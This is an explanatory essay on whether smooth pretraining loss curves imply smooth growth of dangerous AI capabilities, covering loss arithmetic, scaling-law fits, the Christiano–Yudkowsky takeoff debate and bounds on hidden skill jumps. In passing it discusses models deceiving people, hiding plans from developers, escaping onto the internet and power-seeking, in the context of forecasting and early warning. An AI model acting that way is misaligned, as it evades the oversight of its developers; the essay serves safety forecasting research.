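# Whether smooth pretraining loss curves imply smooth growth of dangerous capabilities

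## What a pretraining loss curve measures and what the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most of its training happens in a stage called pretraining, in which the network processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The pretraining loss measures how badly the predictions fit the text, so lower is better. Since 2020, researchers have found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as training continues and as models grow, and that the curve is regular enough to extrapolate. Some people infer that the models' capabilities, including dangerous ones, will also grow smoothly. Whether that follows depends largely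 on what the loss is an average of.

### Next-token loss and its floor

Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and count each word as one token. Starting from "The", a model might give the five remaining words these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| France | 0.05 | 3.00 |
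| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Paris | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The loss on this sentence is the average of the last column, 1.71 nats per token. Nats are the units for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits, the units for base-2 logarithms. A pretraining loss is the same average over an enormous number of tokens. It weights every token equally, whether the prediction needed only grammar, as with "of", or a fact about the world, as with "Paris".

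Loss is also commonly reported as perplexity or in bits per character. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss in nats. A loss of 1.71 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 5.5, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. Losses per token are hard to compare between models that cut text into tokens of different lengths, and bits per character corrects for this. Tokens averaged 4.3 characters in the web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). On that text, a loss of 1.71 nats per token would be 2.47 bits per token, or about 0.57 bits per character.

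No predictor can bring the loss to zero, because earlier text does not settle what comes next. If "capital" really does follow "The" one time in a hundred, then 0.01 was the right probability to give it, and no further training should change it. The uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would face, averaged over the text, is the text's entropy, and it is the floor under the loss. Whatever a model's loss has above the floor comes from the mismatch between its probabilities and the true ones. Information theorists measure that mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree:

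loss = entropy of the text + divergence between true and predicted probabilities

Successful training shrinks the divergence, so the loss approaches the entropy from above, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) called the entropy the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss. Training can lower only the reducible loss, which reflects anything the model has yet to learn about predicting its text.

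### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as something else grows. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, write the usual form as

L(a) = k·a^(−α) + E

where *a* is the quantity that grows (training steps, data or model size), *E* is the floor, *k* sets the height of the curve and the exponent α its rate of fall. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the reducible part, L − E, is a straight line.

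Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, made the first systematic study of how loss scales in language models. They trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that loss followed power laws in model size, data and computation, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponents were small. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, and the fitted exponent for computation implies that using ten times as much multiplies the loss by about 0.89. They used formulas without *E*, but noted that the trends must level off somewhere because language has entropy.

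Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. From more than 400 training runs they fitted a formula with one term for the number of parameters, *N*, and one for the number of training tokens, *D*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The work by Hoffmann and colleagues is best known for recommending that model size and training data grow in equal proportion as computation increases. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same amount of computation.

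Their estimate of the floor was 1.69 nats per token. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the same formula and got 1.82. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, the older and newer fits give nearly the same total loss, 1.92 and 1.97 nats, but the reducible loss, the part above the floor, is 0.23 nats in the older fit and 0.16 in the newer one. So researchers know a model's loss much better than they know how much further it can fall.

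Even a small gap between a model's loss and its floor can matter. Henighan and colleagues took image-generating models whose loss was close to its floor and trained them further to classify pictures. Classification kept improving with model size even where the generative loss had nearly flattened out.

In this literature, "smooth" means that the measurements lie close to a simple curve. Researchers add some of this smoothness themselves. The loss fluctuates from batch to batch, and Hoffmann and colleagues smoothed it before fitting. The fitted formula is also not guaranteed to hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls a scaling law a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

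### Three axes

People call progress smooth along three different horizontal axes, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

A loss curve can plot loss against the number of steps in a single training run. Each point is then a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at that step. Kaplan and colleagues found that, after a short initial phase, loss follows a power law in the number of steps. Wang and colleagues found the same for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens.

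A loss curve can also plot loss against model size or data across runs, where each point is a separate model trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues used 50 runs for their data curve and 60 for their size curve, tuned the training settings, and drew the curve through the best results. Such a curve describes well-configured training, so a badly configured run lies above it.

The remaining axis, and the one the public sees, is calendar time, with the successive models that companies release as its points. These models differ in their training text, tokens and design, so their losses are not on a common scale, and trend lines over time use other measures. A prominent example comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The length of software task that AI agents complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes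 a human professional, had been doubling about every seven months for six years. That trend reflects much besides pretraining. According to the same report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) and from extra computation at the time of use.

Whether an ability seems to emerge suddenly can depend on the axis used to measure its growth. Suppose an ability improves steadily over a three-month training run. Its growth is gradual when plotted against training steps. But if the company's previous model lacked the ability, users see a jump on the day the new model is released.

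### Capabilities and dangerous capabilities

A capability is something a model can do, including how well it does it and under what conditions. The conditions matter because a model may fail at a task when asked one way and succeed when asked another. A capability jump is a large gain in one capability over a small interval of training steps, model scale or calendar time. What counts as small depends on which of these is used, and for model scale the interval can be wide. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes a rise in GPT-3's three-digit addition accuracy from 8% to 80% as abrupt, although it occurred between versions with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold increase in size.

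A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm if people misused it or if the model itself applied it harmfully. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the scale with tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its nine examples include finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, helping to build weapons, deceiving people, planning over long horizons and building new AI systems. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) offers a more concrete test for weapons, which is whether a model would allow a non-expert to design and synthesise new biological or chemical ones. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish capability from propensity, the tendency of a model to use its capabilities for harm. A loss curve could at most help forecast capability. Shevlane and colleagues also expect the riskiest situations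 to involve several dangerous capabilities at once, so the ability that matters may combine several others, each with its own history of growth.

### Gradual, forecastable, fixed by loss

Arguments about smooth progress often conflate three claims: that an ability grows gradually, that people can forecast its growth, and that pretraining loss determines it, so that any two models with equal loss are equally able. The word "emergence" adds to the confusion because it has been defined as both sudden and unpredictable. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which popularised the term, defines an emergent ability as one that stays near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance, and could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a later definition that also includes both sharpness and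 unpredictability.

An invented ability, translating Welsh, is enough to pull the claims apart.

Suppose first that a developer adds Welsh text to the training data in amounts nobody knows beforehand, and the model's translation score rises by zero to two points every thousand steps. The growth is gradual, but after 40,000 steps the score could be 5 or 75, so a forecast made at the start would have been of little use. The loss doesn't determine the score either, because Welsh is a small fraction of the training text, and two runs with the same average loss can differ widely in how much Welsh they included.

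Now suppose the developer holds back all the Welsh text until step 50,000. The developer knows from earlier runs that the score will rise sharply within the next few hundred steps, so the growth is sudden but predictable. Again, the loss does not determine the score, since another run can reach the same loss on text that contains no Welsh.

Finally, suppose that no model with a loss above 1.90 nats can translate any Welsh, and every model with a loss below 1.90 translates it fluently. Loss then completely determines the ability, but the ability appears suddenly as loss falls. A researcher whose best model has a loss of 1.95 would have only scores of zero to extrapolate from.

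The claim that loss determines ability has some empirical support. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, report that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss perform alike on a range of tests, provided that they share the same training text, tokenisation and architecture. They explain that this was not a foregone conclusion, because the probability of a correct answer depends on the loss on that answer, whereas the pretraining loss is an average over every document. Outside those conditions, ability can change even when the model does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Changing the prompt does not change the parameters, so the pretraining loss stays the same.

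An ability can be partly predictable. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a run's random elements, such as its starting parameters. Performance improved smoothly with scale for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others, but the distribution of results across all seeds shifted continuously. In such a case, one could forecast what share of runs will have an ability at a given size without being able to predict whether the next run will have it.

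### The inference under test

If an ability is a function *f* of the loss, its rate of growth along any axis is the slope of *f* multiplied by the slope of the loss curve. A gently falling loss therefore gives gently growing ability as long as *f* is nowhere steep. Forecasting the ability requires knowing *f* at losses that no model has yet reached. If the ability also depends on other things, those have to behave smoothly as well.

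Researchers who worked on loss curves were cautious from the start about inferring capabilities from them. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and Ganguli and colleagues compared the loss to a seasonal average and specific abilities to the daily weather. Neither remark establishes how large a hidden change can be, or whether dangerous abilities are among those that change abruptly.

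The inference under test is that, because pretraining loss falls along a smooth and predictable curve, dangerous capabilities will also grow smoothly, without large jumps over small intervals of training, scale or time. Six kinds of evidence bear on it:

- mathematical bounds on how far one ability can move for a given change in the average;
- simplified models of learning in which every part is open to inspection;
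- training experiments that follow a single skill;
- measurements of the loss on individual tokens in real language models;
- benchmark scores plotted against loss;
- direct evidence on dangerous capabilities, both from models trained without the relevant text and from tests of models that companies have released.

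## The argument from smooth curves in the debate on how suddenly AI will advance

The inference from loss curves grew out of an older dispute over AI "takeoff", the period in which AI systems would go from being modestly useful to being far more capable than people. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson expected that period to last decades, like the Industrial Revolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risk that AI will destroy humanity, expected it to last between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. His evidence was economic growth and the history of technology, not loss curves. Other people made the argument from loss curves in 2021, in comments on a debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

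### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the debate, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. A four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year instead of about 3%, so the world would have years of obviously abnormal growth as a warning. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, though.

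His main reason was that weaker versions of a valuable technology are usually valuable too, so somebody builds them first. If a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profited from raising half as much to train a weaker AI that would still have transformed the world. Historical examples that support his view include British economic output, which rose along a fairly smooth exponential through the Industrial Revolution, and chess programs, which improved gradually for decades.

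Yudkowsky's counterexamples included AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played Go far better than earlier programs. Christiano replied that too few people had been investing in Go programs to fill in the intermediate steps. In a later session with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano also suggested that AlphaGo's jump was smaller than Yudkowsky thought. He asked whether Yudkowsky would expect a graph of chess programs' strength over time to show a noticeable jump when neural networks arrived.

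Human evolution is a harder case for Christiano. The number of neurons in the brain roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to science and industry. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. He argued that a trait being optimised tends to change gradually, while other traits can change very fast. AI companies will optimise for usefulness, so he expected it to grow smoothly.

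That principle weakens the argument from loss. Pretraining optimises the prediction of text, so the principle predicts a smooth loss curve but allows sudden changes in everything else. Companies also select for abilities that customers pay for, such as programming, and skill at hacking may grow along with skill at programming. But customers don't pay for a model's ability to hide its plans from its developer, so Christiano's reasoning gives less reason to expect that ability to grow smoothly.

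When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in writing, Yudkowsky objected that small differences in a technology often make large differences in its effects. For example, nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. His physical example was a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. Over 10,000 generations, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold if every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 successors, and grows by about the same factor if they produce 1,001. Yudkowsky expected AI to cross a similar threshold when it became able to improve itself, and world output to stay on trend until then.

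That made the disagreement hard to test, because steady growth that ends in sudden catastrophe looks like any other steady growth until the catastrophe. The two men eventually agreed on a bet about when an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the bet was only loosely connected to their dispute.

### Barnett's graph and Gwern's reply

The argument from loss entered the debate through a disagreement about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020. Yudkowsky saw GPT-3 as a surprising leap. Matthew Barnett, who works on forecasting AI progress, replied with a graph of language models' results over time on the Penn Treebank, a body of text that researchers had long used as a test. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but only by one or two years of ordinary progress. Barnett called this a discontinuity, though not a very shocking one.

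His horizontal axis was calendar time, so the graph was not a scaling law. It showed that the field had been lowering perplexity at a fairly steady rate, and that a model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor had stayed fairly close to that trend.

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, replied that perplexity had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered. He wrote that no one could have known from a score of 0.80 bits per character that a model at that level would be useful, when a model at 0.90 was largely useless and one at 0.95 was a toy. He then imagined questioning a forecaster who had extrapolated the line. The forecaster could not say at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, at what size it would learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, or how much economic value another 0.01 bits per character would bring, only that the line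 would stay straight. Gwern had already complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that AI researchers had no coherent model of how progress happened or why GPT-3 had been possible.

The change in loss in Gwern's figures is larger than it may seem. At 4.3 characters per token, the ratio in the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a tenth of a bit per character is about 0.3 nats per token. Chinchilla's entire reducible loss is smaller than that in both of the fits described earlier, although the comparison is rough because the texts differ. A defender of the inference could therefore say that a large gain in usefulness came with a large fall in loss, but not that anyone knew beforehand which tenth of a bit would bring the gain.

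Gwern also offered an explanation for the smoothness, using the image of stacked sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves that rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. He applied the image both to inventions and to the abilities inside a model. He argued that a trend in technology continues only because researchers keep finding a new method when the old one runs out, so the trend doesn't guarantee that they will find the next. For models, he believed that the overall perplexity curve averages hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs. This belief appears in the longer text of his comment, which a reader reposted under *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage*, a post about a 2023 paper of that name. In 2021 it was a conjecture. If it is right, the overall curve should be smooth even when every component is abrupt, so its smoothness is not evidence that the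 components are smooth.

Gwern did accept some trend lines. He agreed that a trend in Elo ratings, which are calculated from players' wins and losses in Go and chess, measures what people actually care about. If an equivalent rating existed for the ability to take over the world, and it followed a smooth curve, he would use that curve as his baseline.

Another commenter pointed out that nobody had a formula connecting perplexity to hacking, like the one that connects Elo ratings to wins. Suppose the best Go program's rating rises steadily towards the rating of human professionals. A program 400 points below its opponent can expect to score about 9%, and one 400 points above about 91%. The surge in victories may look sudden, but anyone who extrapolates the rating can use the Elo formula to predict it.

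### The "shell game" and the replies to it

Yudkowsky took up Gwern's questions and accused gradualists of a shell game. He wrote that visible abilities do "weird jumpy things", after which gradualists point to some other quantity that stayed smooth and tell everyone to expect smoothness in the abilities. He accepted that smooth trends might underlie even a sudden catastrophe. Someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could tell where on the trend important abilities appear, but people on Earth have no such record. His complaint is therefore about whether anyone knows how abilities depend on loss, and it is compatible with every ability being a fixed function of loss.

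Christiano rejected the charge. He was willing to forecast how much people pay for AI, which jobs it does and how it scores on existing benchmarks, and he expected all of these to change gradually. Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones, but Christiano would remain sceptical if he could not. One participant also called Gwern's imaginary forecaster a straw man, because people who study large models usually extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about, not just perplexity.

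This reply answers the accusation of switching measures, but it does so by giving up the argument from loss. A forecast based on past revenue needs no assumption about loss, but it does need some past revenue, and a forecast based on benchmark scores needs scores above chance. If no existing model has an ability, there is no data on it yet to extrapolate.

Barnett defended the link between loss and performance, saying he would be surprised to find many strongly non-linear relationships between perplexity and concrete measures of performance. He allowed for exceptions, possibly including arithmetic, but expected them to be harder to find than ordinary cases. As an example, he cited a Google chatbot whose perplexity had a nearly linear relationship with human ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were. He also found it suspicious that the supposedly discontinuous quantities were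 always hard to measure.

The chatbot example gives his argument only limited support. Sensible, specific replies draw on much of what a model learns from text, so one would expect them to improve as the average loss falls. Hacking or designing a pathogen may depend on a narrower set of skills. Someone also responded at the time to the suspicion about measurement, pointing out that arithmetic is easy to score and that GPT-3 had improved at it abruptly.

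Barnett and a critic also disagreed over commercial success. The critic observed that a new kind of language model earns nothing until the models become good enough to sell, and that a perplexity trend does not show when that will happen. Barnett answered that every new product goes from no revenue to some, and that GPT-3's revenue would probably grow continuously from there. The first small sale does not matter much for most products, but the first appearance of a dangerous capability might, if the first model to have it can already do great harm.

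Some participants took a position in between, including one who compared perplexity with the density of transistors on computer chips. The long-running trend in density gave people good reason to expect more changes on the scale of the iPhone, but it did not let them predict the iPhone itself, or when tiny computers would become cheap enough to replace mechanical switches. On this view, a smooth loss curve is evidence that new abilities will keep arriving, but not of what they will be or how abruptly they will appear.

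### Discrete steps in scale

One commenter pointed out that ability can jump between models even if it improves smoothly with scale, because developers train one model and then a much larger one. Performance at arithmetic, for example, may follow a gradual S-curve, but one increase in scale can take it most of the way up the curve.

The size of the effect depends on the spacing of the models. Suppose that success at some task follows a logistic curve, a common kind of S-curve, when plotted against the logarithm of model size, and that success goes from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in size. The largest gain that a single step could bring would then be:

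| Increase in size from one model to the next | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 34% | 66% |
| 10 times | 10% | 90% |
| 100 times | 1% | 99% |

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. A developer that makes a jump that large could see an ability go from nearly absent to nearly perfect, even though models of intermediate size would have shown a gradual rise.

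Whether such a step counts as a jump depends on what one is comparing. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes Katja Grace, who studies discontinuities in the history of technology, as saying that by a jump she usually means one system doing much better than its predecessor. A sudden change during a system's training would matter to her only if it left that system much better than the one before. That definition is reasonable for someone deciding whether to release a finished model, but a developer that wants to stop training before a model becomes dangerous also needs to know how quickly its abilities change during training.

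### Smooth warning signals

In 2022 Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, suggested a way to get a warning of deception or power-seeking before a model behaved that way. He was responding to the idea of a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly broaden and the methods that had kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. On seven tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, scores had turned sharply upward at a certain model size, while the logarithm of the probability that models gave to the correct answer had risen smoothly. Perez suggested tracking the logarithm of the probability that models give to deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. He later clarified that he hoped to predict whether such behaviour would appear, not when.

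Gwern asked at what point on each smooth line one should expect the score to jump. He also objected that Perez had shown smooth lines for tasks on which scores jumped, but not for tasks on which scores stayed flat. If both kinds of task have similar smooth lines, one cannot use the lines to tell whether an ability is about to appear.

Christiano thought the critical value could in principle be found. It would depend on how the test defines success, how long the answers are and how much the model's outputs vary. For instance, if a task requires ten steps in a row, increasing the accuracy of each step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of completing the task from 11% to 60%. He proposed an experiment in which someone who had not seen the large models' scores would try to predict them from the small models' probabilities. He expected the predictions to succeed, but agreed that existing evidence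 did not show that anyone could make them yet.

The two also disagreed about what a smooth line shows about the model. Christiano took it as evidence of gradual change inside the network and attributed the abruptness to the behaviour or the test. Gwern replied that researchers at Anthropic had already found an abrupt internal change, the formation of circuits called induction heads, that was nearly invisible in the loss. Christiano accepted the example and added that larger models probably go through many such events, each important for some subtask but invisible in the overall loss curve. He did not think this explained the BIG-bench results, because there the smooth probabilities and the abrupt scores came from the same questions. He also noted that networks learning parity, the task of telling whether a count is odd or even, can make hidden progress before their scores improve, though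 someone would have to know where to look for it.

This is a substantial concession from the leading gradualist. By Christiano's own account, smooth overall loss is compatible with sudden gains in particular abilities. The only gradualist claim he kept here was a guess that deception would develop more smoothly than any of the tasks under discussion, because larger combinations of skills tend to develop more smoothly than their parts.

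That guess depends on how the skills combine. If an ability is an average of many skills learned at different times, adding more skills makes its growth smoother. If the ability requires every skill to work, adding more skills makes its growth steeper, as with the task that requires ten steps in a row. Helping with an essay is closer to an average, since a model with weak grammar can still contribute ideas. Carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish is closer to a chain in which any failed step ends the attempt.

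Other participants doubted that the signal would exist where it was most needed. Researchers can measure the probability a model gives to the correct answer to a benchmark question, but nobody has a text whose probability would indicate a model's ability to tamper with the software that runs a computer's chips. The signal can mislead even for ordinary questions. In one published example, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together as models grew and separated only at the scale where accuracy began to improve.

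### The argument since 2022

The same disagreement continued in later work. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, explained why important abilities might arrive late and barely affect the loss. A model first memorises an enormous number of facts, because doing so lowers the loss a great deal. Reasoning and following instructions help predict the next token only "once in a great while", so training does little to develop them until the model has learned the facts. He expected abilities to keep appearing unevenly and abruptly.

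In notes he added in 2025, Gwern wrote that his most important wrong prediction was that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to release powerful models to the public. The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 made them change course. By his account, ChatGPT was a somewhat improved version of an earlier model with a more convenient interface, and nobody foresaw how popular it would become. So AI's effect on the world changed suddenly without a comparable change in the underlying model.

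*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage* found that some apparent jumps in ability disappear when a test gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. In the comments on the paper, one reader said he did not know at what perplexity a model could develop new pathogens or meaningfully improve its own training. Another replied that if researchers built a good benchmark for hacking and scored it in the right way, they could predict the scale at which models would reach any given level. Critics answered that it is easy to choose a scoring rule that makes progress look smooth once the results are in. About two and a half years after the paper appeared, one critic asked what the smoother scores had successfully predicted since.

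Partial credit also has a limit, as a sympathetic commenter acknowledged. People might be safe from an AI that can design 90% of a pathogen but not from one that can design a complete, deadly one. In that case, a smooth partial score helps with forecasting only if forecasters know how it relates to complete success.

By 2026, arguments from smooth curves usually cited measures other than loss. An index that combines scores from many benchmarks has risen almost linearly, while the length of software task that AI agents can complete has grown exponentially or faster. If ability were proportional to task length, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a larger advance than all the progress before it, but on the index it is an ordinary increment. Whether progress looks steady depends on the measure, and there is no established way to convert either measure into dangerous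 capability.

### The inference as numbered premises

The participants never wrote the argument from loss out in full. A version strong enough to reach its conclusion needs six premises:

1. Pretraining loss has fallen along a smooth curve as developers have added computation, data and parameters.
2. The loss of future models will continue along that curve.
3. Among models of a similar kind, pretraining loss determines how good a model is at each dangerous task.
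4. Ability at a dangerous task is nowhere a steep function of loss.
5. Each new model has only a slightly lower loss than the one before it.
6. Nothing outside pretraining, such as a new prompting method or a new kind of post-training, adds a large amount of dangerous ability at once.
7. Therefore, dangerous capabilities will grow without large jumps from one model to the next.

The final step is arithmetic. If each one-nat fall in loss can raise ability by at most *K* points, then a fall of Δ nats between two models raises ability by at most *K* × Δ points. All six premises are empirical, and some have much more support than others.

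The smoothness of past loss curves is well established, and extending them to somewhat larger models has often worked. The evidence that loss determines ability comes from ordinary benchmarks and from models that share their training text and design. Developers partly control how close successive models are in loss, since they can train intermediate sizes or skip them. The premise about changes outside pretraining is already doubtful, since prompting models to work step by step sharply improved their arithmetic without changing their loss.

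Barnett and Gwern disagreed mainly about steepness. Barnett cited the Google chatbot, whose ratings tracked perplexity closely, and he expected most other measures to behave similarly. Gwern's evidence was that GPT-3 had gained abilities nobody had predicted from its perplexity. Neither had an estimate of *K* for any dangerous capability.

Christiano's original argument does not depend on the premises about loss, but it does depend on the empirical premise that dangerous abilities improve in step with the abilities companies are paying to improve.

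## What the average loss can bound by arithmetic

Arithmetic does give a value for *K*, the most an ability can rise for each nat the loss falls, if we substitute something close to ability: the loss on the tokens that a particular skill helps to predict. Because the pretraining loss is an average over all tokens, a small change in it limits how far the loss on any set of tokens can have moved, and the limit is tighter for larger sets. Much improvement in a skill that helps with a tenth of all tokens would visibly lower the average, whereas a skill that helps with only one token in a million can improve just as much without a visible change.

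### Share times drop

Divide the tokens of a text into groups so that each token belongs to exactly one. Let fₖ stand for the share of all tokens that fall in group *k*, and ℓₖ for the model's average loss on them. The overall loss is the sum, over all groups, of share times loss:

L = Σ fₖ·ℓₖ

If the loss on group *k* drops by dₖ nats while the loss on every other group stays the same, the overall loss falls by fₖ·dₖ, the group's share times its drop.

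*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same sum. In its theory, a network either has or has not learned each of a long list of skills, whose use frequencies follow a power law. Learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from *b* to *a*, so it lowers the mean loss by (b − a) times the skill's use frequency. The simplest version of the theory assumes that each token depends on at most one skill. Real tokens often depend on several, but the formula still works for one skill at a time if every token that the skill helps to predict is in one group and all other tokens are in another. When skills share tokens, however, adding up their separate effects can give the wrong total.

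Now take two checkpoints between which the overall loss fell by ΔL. Part of that fall, fₖ·dₖ, came from group *k*, and the rest came from the other groups. If none of the other groups got worse, their part is zero or more, so group *k* cannot account for more than the whole:

dₖ ≤ ΔL / fₖ

For the loss on a group of tokens, *K* is at most 1/fₖ. This bound is 10 for a group that makes up a tenth of the text and 1,000,000 for one that makes up one token in a million.

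The condition that no group gets worse matters a good deal. Suppose that group *k* holds 1% of the tokens and the overall loss falls by 0.01 nats. Without regressions elsewhere, the loss on the group fell by at most 1 nat. But if the other 99% of tokens got worse by an average of 0.01 nats, they pushed the overall loss up by 0.0099, and the group must have improved by 1.99 nats to produce the fall that the developer observed. In general, let *R* be the sum of share times rise over all the groups that got worse. The limit becomes

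dₖ ≤ (ΔL + R) / fₖ

The loss curve shows ΔL but not *R*. If a developer shifts the training mixture towards code halfway through a run, the model may get better at code and worse at poetry while the curve stays flat. For the same reason, two models with equal loss can have different abilities.

### The limit from the floor

Another limit needs no assumption about regressions. Each group has its own floor hₖ, the entropy of its tokens given the text before them, and a model's expected loss on the group cannot be lower than that. The excess, ℓₖ − hₖ, is therefore never negative. Multiplying each group's excess by its share and adding up gives the overall reducible loss, L − H, where *H* is the entropy of the whole text. Since no term in this sum is negative, no single term can exceed the total:

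ℓₖ − hₖ ≤ (L − H) / fₖ

The left side is the total improvement still possible for group *k*, whether it comes in one step or over many years as models get larger.

The limit depends on the reducible loss. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, the older fit described earlier gives 0.23 nats and the newer one gives 0.16. The older figure uses more precise constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the source files of the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. The rounded constants printed in that paper give 0.25. If the reducible loss is 0.25 nats, the loss on a group with 5% of the tokens can fall by at most 5 more nats on average. For a group that makes up one in a million tokens, the limit is 250,000 nats. This is no restriction, because a model that gives the right token a probability of one in a billion has a loss of only 21 nats on that token.

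Even these figures for the reducible loss may be too precise. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) raised the sum of the usual formula's model-size and data terms to a fitted power, which lets the benefit of more data depend on model size. On their 134 training runs, the new formula predicted held-out losses better than the old one and lowered the estimated floor from 1.75 nats to 1.14. On the Chinchilla measurements, the two formulas gave more similar floors, 1.85 and 1.91, both above Besiroglu and colleagues' 1.82. Videau and colleagues explain that training runs determine the total loss well but not how much of it is floor, because none of the runs came close to levelling off.

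Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, met the same difficulty in a European project to build language models. The usual formula gave a floor of 1.42 nats, and the newer one gave 1.03. The newer formula also had about a third of the error on a 1.7-billion-parameter model they left out of the fit.

Overestimating the floor is a more serious error than underestimating it, which only makes the limit looser than necessary. If the estimate is too high, the reducible loss is larger than the developer thinks, and a skill may have more room to improve than the calculated limit allows.

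### Worked cases, and the noise in measured losses

A model can suddenly learn a skill that helps to predict one token in a million while its overall loss barely changes. If the probability it gives to the right token rises from 0.5% to 74%, the loss on those tokens drops by the natural logarithm of 0.74/0.005, which is 5 nats, but the overall loss falls by only 0.000005 nats. A training text the size of Chinchilla's, 1.4 trillion tokens, would still contain 1.4 million uses of such a skill.

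Whether anyone could notice a fall of that size depends on how much losses vary for unrelated reasons. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens five times, changing only the random seed. With their best settings, the final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats. Set against that figure, jumps of various sizes look like this:

| Share of tokens | Drop in loss on those tokens | Fall in overall loss | Fall, in standard deviations between runs |
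|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 nats | 0.000005 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 nats | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 nats | 0.005 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 nats | 0.05 | 19 |

Other experiments found smaller and larger variation. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports losses for 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on three separately sampled pools of a billion tokens. The standard deviation across pools ranged from 0.0002 to 0.003 nats, depending on the training settings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), 300-million-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens differed by about 0.008 nats. Variation between very large runs may well be lower than between these small models, but even the smallest of these figures is about 40 times the effect of the one-in-a-million skill.

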